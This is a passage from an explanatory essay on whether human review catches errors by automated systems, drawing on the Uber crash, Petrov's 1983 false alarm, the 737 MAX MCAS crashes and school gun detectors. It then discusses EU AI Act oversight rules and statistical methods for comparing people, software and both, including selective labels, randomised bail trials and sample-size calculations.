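The safety driver had been looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. It also blamed Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one and had done too little to guard against inattention. A person could have seen the hazard, but only by watching the road continuously, because the alarm came 0.2 seconds before the crash, too late for a person to respond.

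Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency brake whenever Uber's software was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash, its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations are the manufacturer's own, but they suggest that a second automatic system would have helped more than a more attentive supervisor. Fleet data on emergency braking make that plausible.

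### A false missile warning in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, correctly reported a false alarm to his superiors. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flare of rocket engines.

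In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The system was new and he didn't fully trust it, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He relied on the radars and on his knowledge of how an attack was likely to begin and how unlikely one was on an ordinary night, rather than on a closer look at the satellite signal. Most reviewers in laboratory experiments have no such knowledge.

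The record has serious gaps. The Soviet authorities published no investigation, and the story became public only in the 1990s, through Petrov and a former commander. Petrov said he had put the chances that the alarm was real at about even, so his report was less confident than the legend suggests. He had no authority to launch anything. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations argued that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision would have required confirmation from several systems. The mission had a reason to make Russia's safeguards look good, but nobody can say what Petrov's superiors would have done with a different report.

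One correct rejection also reveals little about ability. An officer who dismissed every warning would have done just as well that night but would have missed a real attack. Petrov's reasoning is better evidence than his result because it shows what kind of information can let a person correct a machine.

### A veto that lasted five seconds

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the air, and in both crashes that sensor gave a false reading.

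A pilot could counter MCAS with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot released the switch if the sensor still read too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that this happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. The pilots hadn't heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. They could see the nose dropping, but the faulty sensor had also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude. The NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to MCAS in a simulator without those alerts, and had assumed a faster and simpler response than the crews managed.

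After the first crash, Boeing reminded pilots that they could cut power to the motor that moves the tail. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but they were flying too fast to turn the manual wheel that replaces the motor. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off.

The pilots were on the loop, able to override the software, and each override was correct but temporary. The redesigned software compares both sensors. It also acts only once for each event and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull, so their override lasts.

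The Lion Air aircraft had flown with the same fault the evening before. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor and reached Jakarta safely. Their entry in the technical log didn't mention the stall warning or that they had switched off the motor, so neither the engineers nor the next crew knew how serious the problem was. The correction was lost at the handover, much like the cancelled alert at Kenwood.

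### Mechanisms without rates

The four questions give a different pattern of answers in almost every case:

| Case | Where the error arose | Could a person see it? | Was there time? | Did the right decision take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenwood | Gun detector, then the principal's call | Yes, and three people did | 17 minutes after the cancellation | No |
| Antioch | Gun detector | Nobody received an alert | None from an alert | There was no alert to decide on |
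| Detroit and New York arrests | Face search, then line-up | Yes, with evidence other than the face | Weeks or more | Nobody made it before the arrest |
| Patriot and Tornado | Classification and identification | Barely | About a minute | Nobody made it |
| Uber test car | Driving software, then the supervisor | Yes, by watching the road | A few seconds | Too late |
| Soviet warning | Satellite system | Yes, by inference | Minutes | Yes |
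| 737 MAX crashes | Sensor and software | The effects, but not the cause | Minutes, under heavy load | Only briefly |

Kenwood alone shows that cancelling an alert does not always stop the police. A school district can test its own system by cancelling a drill alert and seeing who still makes a call. "Add a human" is also too vague a remedy for the cases in the table. Antioch needed a different sensor, the arrests needed independent evidence, and Kenwood needed a cancellation that worked.

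A person's correction held in only one of the table's seven cases, the 1983 warning, but these cases can't show how often human review works because investigations nearly always begin with harm. If reviewers stop 9,990 of 10,000 false alarms, investigators may write ten reports, each describing a check that failed. A reader with only one of those reports can't tell whether the reviewers stopped 99.9% of false alarms or half of them.

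Investigations leave out many cases in which human review worked. Baltimore County's records show that staff have received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to The Baltimore Banner. Nobody investigates when a reviewer sees that the supposed gun is an umbrella and cancels the alert. Investigators documented the Lion Air crew's safe landing mainly because the next crew to fly the plane crashed.

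Machines also have successes that go unreported. Julian Jones, the county councilman who had demanded a review after Kenwood, said that officials had shown him examples in which Omnilert's information helped to prevent bad outcomes, but the joint statement with the schools and police describes none of them. Some misses go unnoticed too. If a student carries a gun past the cameras undetected and takes it home without firing it, there is no alert or shooting to investigate.

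## Why the comparisons are weak and what a sound one needs

Field records and investigations both leave out threats that nobody noticed. Research on human review has several other gaps, and pooling studies with the same gaps doesn't close them.

### Where the law requires a person

Most studies don't measure how the machine performs alone. These include the Iowa State experiment with crowd video and most of the pooled studies on generative AI. Often the law prevents it, because a hospital or police force that must keep a person in charge can't hand half its cases to a machine for an experiment.

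The European Union's AI Act, the best-known law of this kind, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them (European Commission, *Article 14*, current text). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. These rules don't require a person to approve each output, so a system could in principle comply even if it acts on its own while someone watches with a stop button.

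The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. According to the Act's explanatory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one of the two people may be the system's operator.

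With a second check, reviewers also reject more true matches. Howard's volunteers who saw a "same person" label accepted 72% of true matches and 25% of false ones. If two such reviewers judged independently, both would accept 52% of the true matches and 6% of the false ones. The drop in accepted false matches would be smaller in practice because the same lookalikes fool different people, as in Detroit.

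These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Existing systems may have longer to comply. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes a grace period for them, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists dates as late as December 2030.

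So Article 14 can't be why the studies published so far lack a machine-alone arm, though older rules and professional duties may be. It needn't prevent a later study from including one either, because the two-person rule forbids acting on an unconfirmed match, and measuring the machine alone requires only a record of what the software would have done. The Act also allows police to use live facial recognition in public only for certain purposes, which Mishcon de Reya says include preventing an imminent threat to life and finding a suspect in a serious crime. A police trial would therefore have to use deployments that are lawful anyway.

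### What alarm records leave out

Nobody can calculate a system's sensitivity without a count of its misses:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{true alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

A log of alarms, however carefully staff check each one, contains no misses. The checkpoint's log of 95 true and 9,999 false alarms fits any of these cases:

| Weapons that passed through | Misses | Sensitivity |
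|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 95% |
| 190 | 95 | 50% |
| 950 | 855 | 10% |

The positive predictive value is 0.9% in every row.

Two systems that scan the same bags are easier to compare. Suppose staff open every bag that either system flags, and one system finds 95 weapons while the other finds 85. The first missed 10 fewer, whatever the total number of weapons, because that total is the same for both. This difference and the difference in false actions are enough to choose between the systems with the cost formula. In *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*, a collection of conference abstracts, G. A. Holtman and colleagues list a similar design among six for studying rare conditions. As in the heart-monitor study, anything both systems miss goes uncounted, so two poor systems can look equally good.

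### Outcomes known only for the cases acted on

Even when there is an alarm, staff often learn whether it was real only if they act on it. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. For example, a bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a medical example, in which only patients whom doctors test receive a diagnosis. The child-protection hotline in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) is closer to alarm review, where staff see the outcome of a call only if they decided to look into it.

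With alarm-only review, the checkpoint searches about 585 bags and finds a weapon in 85 or 86 of them. The officer has already screened out most of the false alarms, so an analyst who judged the software by the searched bags alone would conclude that 15% of its alarms are true, when the real figure is 0.9%.

One possible fix is to compare each dismissed bag with similar bags that staff searched. This works only if the records contain the information the officer relied on. If an officer dismissed an alarm because of something the passenger said, the analyst can't see that reason. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such reasons leads to misleading evaluations. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that the data generally narrow the answer only to a range when the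 decision-maker knows more than the records contain.

Another approach, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), uses cases on which human experts agree. If they all dismiss a kind of case, the software can learn from their decisions in place of the missing outcomes. This may be a sensible way to train software, but it's a poor way to compare software with people, because it counts the experts as right wherever they agree.

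Selective labels can also give a good technique a bad reputation. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024) gives the example of breast MRI. Early studies in the 1990s included only the few cases that went on to biopsy, so harmless findings that doctors had correctly left alone didn't count in the technique's favour, and it was notorious for false alarms for about two decades.

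### Comparing people, AI and both with half the outcomes missing

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how a trial can avoid much of this problem. Its example comes from bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person on a signature or demands cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment recommends one or the other, based mainly on the person's age and criminal record. In 1,891 cases, a random draw decided whether the judge saw the recommendation.

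The judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or by demanding cash from someone who would have committed none. The first error is visible, but the second isn't, because nobody knows what the person would have done after an unconditional release. The random draw makes up for this. On average, it puts the same share of harmless people in both groups, so if the judge releases more of them in one group, the judge must be demanding needless bail from fewer:

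$$\text{needless bail}_{\text{with}} - \text{needless bail}_{\text{without}} = \text{harmless releases}_{\text{without}} - \text{harmless releases}_{\text{with}}$$

The court can count everything on the right-hand side. The same reasoning works at the checkpoint, where searching a bag shows whether it holds a weapon. If officers without software find 40 weapons in half a million bags, and officers with software find 47 in another half million chosen at random, then the officers with software missed about 7 fewer, apart from chance. This estimate doesn't require knowing how many weapons got through.

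No group in the trial left the decision to the formula. The researchers knew its recommendation in every case, so the only outcomes missing from this comparison were for people the formula would have released but the judge did not. In the group where judges were not shown the recommendations, there were 89 such people, or 9.4%. If one of them would have committed a crime, the judge was right and the formula wrong; otherwise, the reverse was true. The difference in error rates is therefore uncertain by up to 19 percentage points. Using the other group as well, where such people made up 7.4%, narrows this to about 15.

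Even so, the formula on its own would have demanded needless cash bail more often than the judge, and seeing its advice made no clear difference to the judge's error rate. For new violent crime, the judge was preferable if a needless demand for cash is at least 0.35 times as bad as a release followed by such a crime. For failure to appear in court, the threshold was 1.63. Below those thresholds the data were inconclusive, and the formula was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

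Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the case details to Llama 3, an open language model that is now outdated, and its recommendations also included needless bail more often than the judge's decisions did. Anyone could test a newer model on the same records without running another trial. The researchers present all these results as an illustration of the method because they had data from only about 40% of the full trial's cases.

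The method rests on several assumptions, which Ben-Michael and colleagues set out in the version published in 2025:

- A random draw decides who gets the recommendation, or recorded facts fully account for it, and every case has some chance of either.
- The recommendation affects the outcome only through the judge's decision. If the arrested person heard about it and behaved differently as a result, the comparison would fail.
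- One case doesn't influence the next. The researchers used only first arrests to make this more plausible.

The method doesn't require the assumption that the judge relied only on recorded facts, which is its main advantage over matching similar cases. But it defines the right decision by what would happen after a release, so demanding cash bail from someone who would commit a crime with or without bail counts as correct.

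In monitoring, the most doubtful assumption is that one case doesn't affect another. An officer who has dealt with a detector's false alarms all morning may distrust a better detector in the afternoon. Randomly assigning whole shifts or officers, instead of single bags, would reduce that problem. The ranges also become much less useful when threats are rare. If the checkpoint let the software act alone, it would search about 9,500 bags per million that officers now clear. Without opening them, the airport knows only that between 0 and 9,500 contain a weapon. In the example, the true number is 9 or 10.

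### How many threats it takes

Suppose one arrangement misses 1% of threats and another misses 2%. A standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of seeing one where none exists, if each arrangement faced

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.98)}{(0.02 - 0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

real threats. The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. To get the number of cases, Monti and colleagues divide by the base rate. At one threat in 10,000, each arrangement needs about 23 million cases. At one in ten million, it needs 23 billion.

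Measuring even one system takes many cases when the event it detects is rare. Monti and colleagues calculate that 692 patients are enough to estimate a fracture detector's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, if the sensitivity is around 90% and one patient in five has a fracture. If one patient in 10,000 had a fracture, the same precision would take about 1.4 million patients.

In a *paired* design, both arrangements judge the same cases. How much this saves depends on how often they disagree, which *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* includes in its calculation alongside the base rate. For miss rates of 1% and 2%, the totals are roughly:

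| Design | Real threats in total | Cases at one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 4,600 | 46 million |
| Same cases, independent misses | 2,300 | 23 million |
| Same cases, the better arrangement's misses all shared | 780 | 7.8 million |

Pairing, in which both arrangements judge the same bags, prevents either from getting harder cases by chance. But only one decision can take effect on each bag, so the trial can't observe the delays and other consequences the other decision would have caused. An officer also can't judge an image afresh after seeing it once, so comparing decisions with and without the software requires two officers or a long gap between viewings.

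Inserting test threats reduces the number of bags needed far more. If the airport adds one test threat per hundred bags, by threat image projection or with undercover testers, it reaches 2,300 threats in 230,000 bags. But this makes threats a hundred times as common, officers may recognise some of the fakes, and testers can't think of every weapon or hiding place. Inserted threats are therefore better for comparing two arrangements than for estimating how many real weapons either lets through.

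### When the test differs from the job

Thresholds can make a comparison unfair. A vendor that expects people to check every alarm, as Omnilert does, can use a sensitive setting. At the checkpoint's most sensitive setting, the officer prevents about 47,500 needless searches but adds about 10 misses. However, no airport would use that setting without a reviewer. The officer and the sensitive software together find 8 more weapons than the software alone at its strictest setting, but make 1,500 more needless searches. In this comparison, the officer seems to reduce misses and add needless searches, the opposite of the first. A fair study should choose the best threshold for each arrangement, using the same cost ratio.

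Operators may also have replaced the software by the time a study appears. The technicians in the heart-monitor study had used an older program than the AI that outperformed them. Gaube and colleagues add that a model's accuracy can change while it is in use and the time between development and deployment is getting shorter.

People may also act differently when nothing depends on their answer, as with the NHS arbiters who judged old mammograms.

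*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* points out that deploying a system can change how people behave afterwards. When adversaries adapt to a system, selective labels can hide the change. If smugglers move their weapons to bags that nobody opens, the measured miss rate stays the same.

Finally, vendors and operators own much of the data, including the heart-monitor recordings, and they don't always publish the errors, such as the F-16 system's needless pull-ups. Outside researchers can't check a comparison without the raw decisions, including those that went badly.

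### A sound comparison, step by step

Suppose the airport wants to know whether an officer should confirm the software's alarms. Before anyone collects data, it should write down which errors count and how much weight each one gets, so that nobody can choose the weights afterwards to favor one arrangement. The errors include letting a gun through, searching a harmless bag and stopping the belt too late. Managers may disagree about the weights, so the airport can set a range, such as treating one missed weapon as equal to between 100 and 10,000 needless searches, and report which arrangement does better at each ratio.

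The next step is *shadow running*, in which the software processes live bags without affecting what happens to them. It logs the time, the software version and its score for every bag, and officers can't see the output. Analysts can later use the scores to test any threshold. This step shows how many alarms the software would raise and whether it would have flagged the weapons that officers found. It can't show whether the other alarms are true, because nobody opens those bags.

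The airport then starts acting on the alarms and randomises the human review. An officer gives a verdict on every alarm, then a random draw decides whether the verdict stands or the bag is searched regardless. If the draw sends half of the alarmed bags to a search, the airport searches about 4,750 additional bags per million, all of which the officer had dismissed, and learns what was in them. With the invented officer, who dismisses 10% of true alarms, the airport would need just under 3 million bags to estimate that share to within about 5 percentage points.

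Officers who know that half of their verdicts don't count may become careless, so a smaller share might be better, though the trial would take longer. This step also suits only responses with mild consequences. Nobody should send armed police to a school because of a random draw, so a school district would have to use drills or recorded alarms.

To find what the software missed, staff must open some of the bags that it cleared. If they opened a simple random sample of 10,000 of the 990,000 cleared bags and found nothing, there could still be nearly 300 weapons in the rest, and the software's sensitivity could be as low as 24%. It's more efficient to sample mostly bags that scored just below the threshold. In the checkpoint example, the 40,000 highest-scoring cleared bags contain 4 of the 5 missed weapons, so a bag from that group is about 20 times as likely to contain a weapon as a cleared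 bag picked at random. Analysts then have to weight each find to account for the chance that staff would pick that bag. A few of the lowest-scoring bags belong in the sample too, because a smuggler would imitate those.

The logs should also record when each alarm sounded, when somebody decided, and when the decision took effect. The slowest responses matter more than the average because they are the ones that come too late. A study that stopped timing when the reviewers at Kenwood cancelled the alert would have counted the case as a success.

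A sound comparison reports results separately for different groups of people and kinds of threat, because an average can hide differences in their error rates. In the bail trial, the formula's needless calls for cash bail were especially common among non-white people. Precise estimates for small groups require larger samples. If a group makes up a tenth of passengers and carries weapons at the same rate as everyone else, estimating its miss rate as precisely as the overall rate takes ten times as many bags. One airport may never screen that many, but several could pool their counts if they agreed beforehand on what to record.
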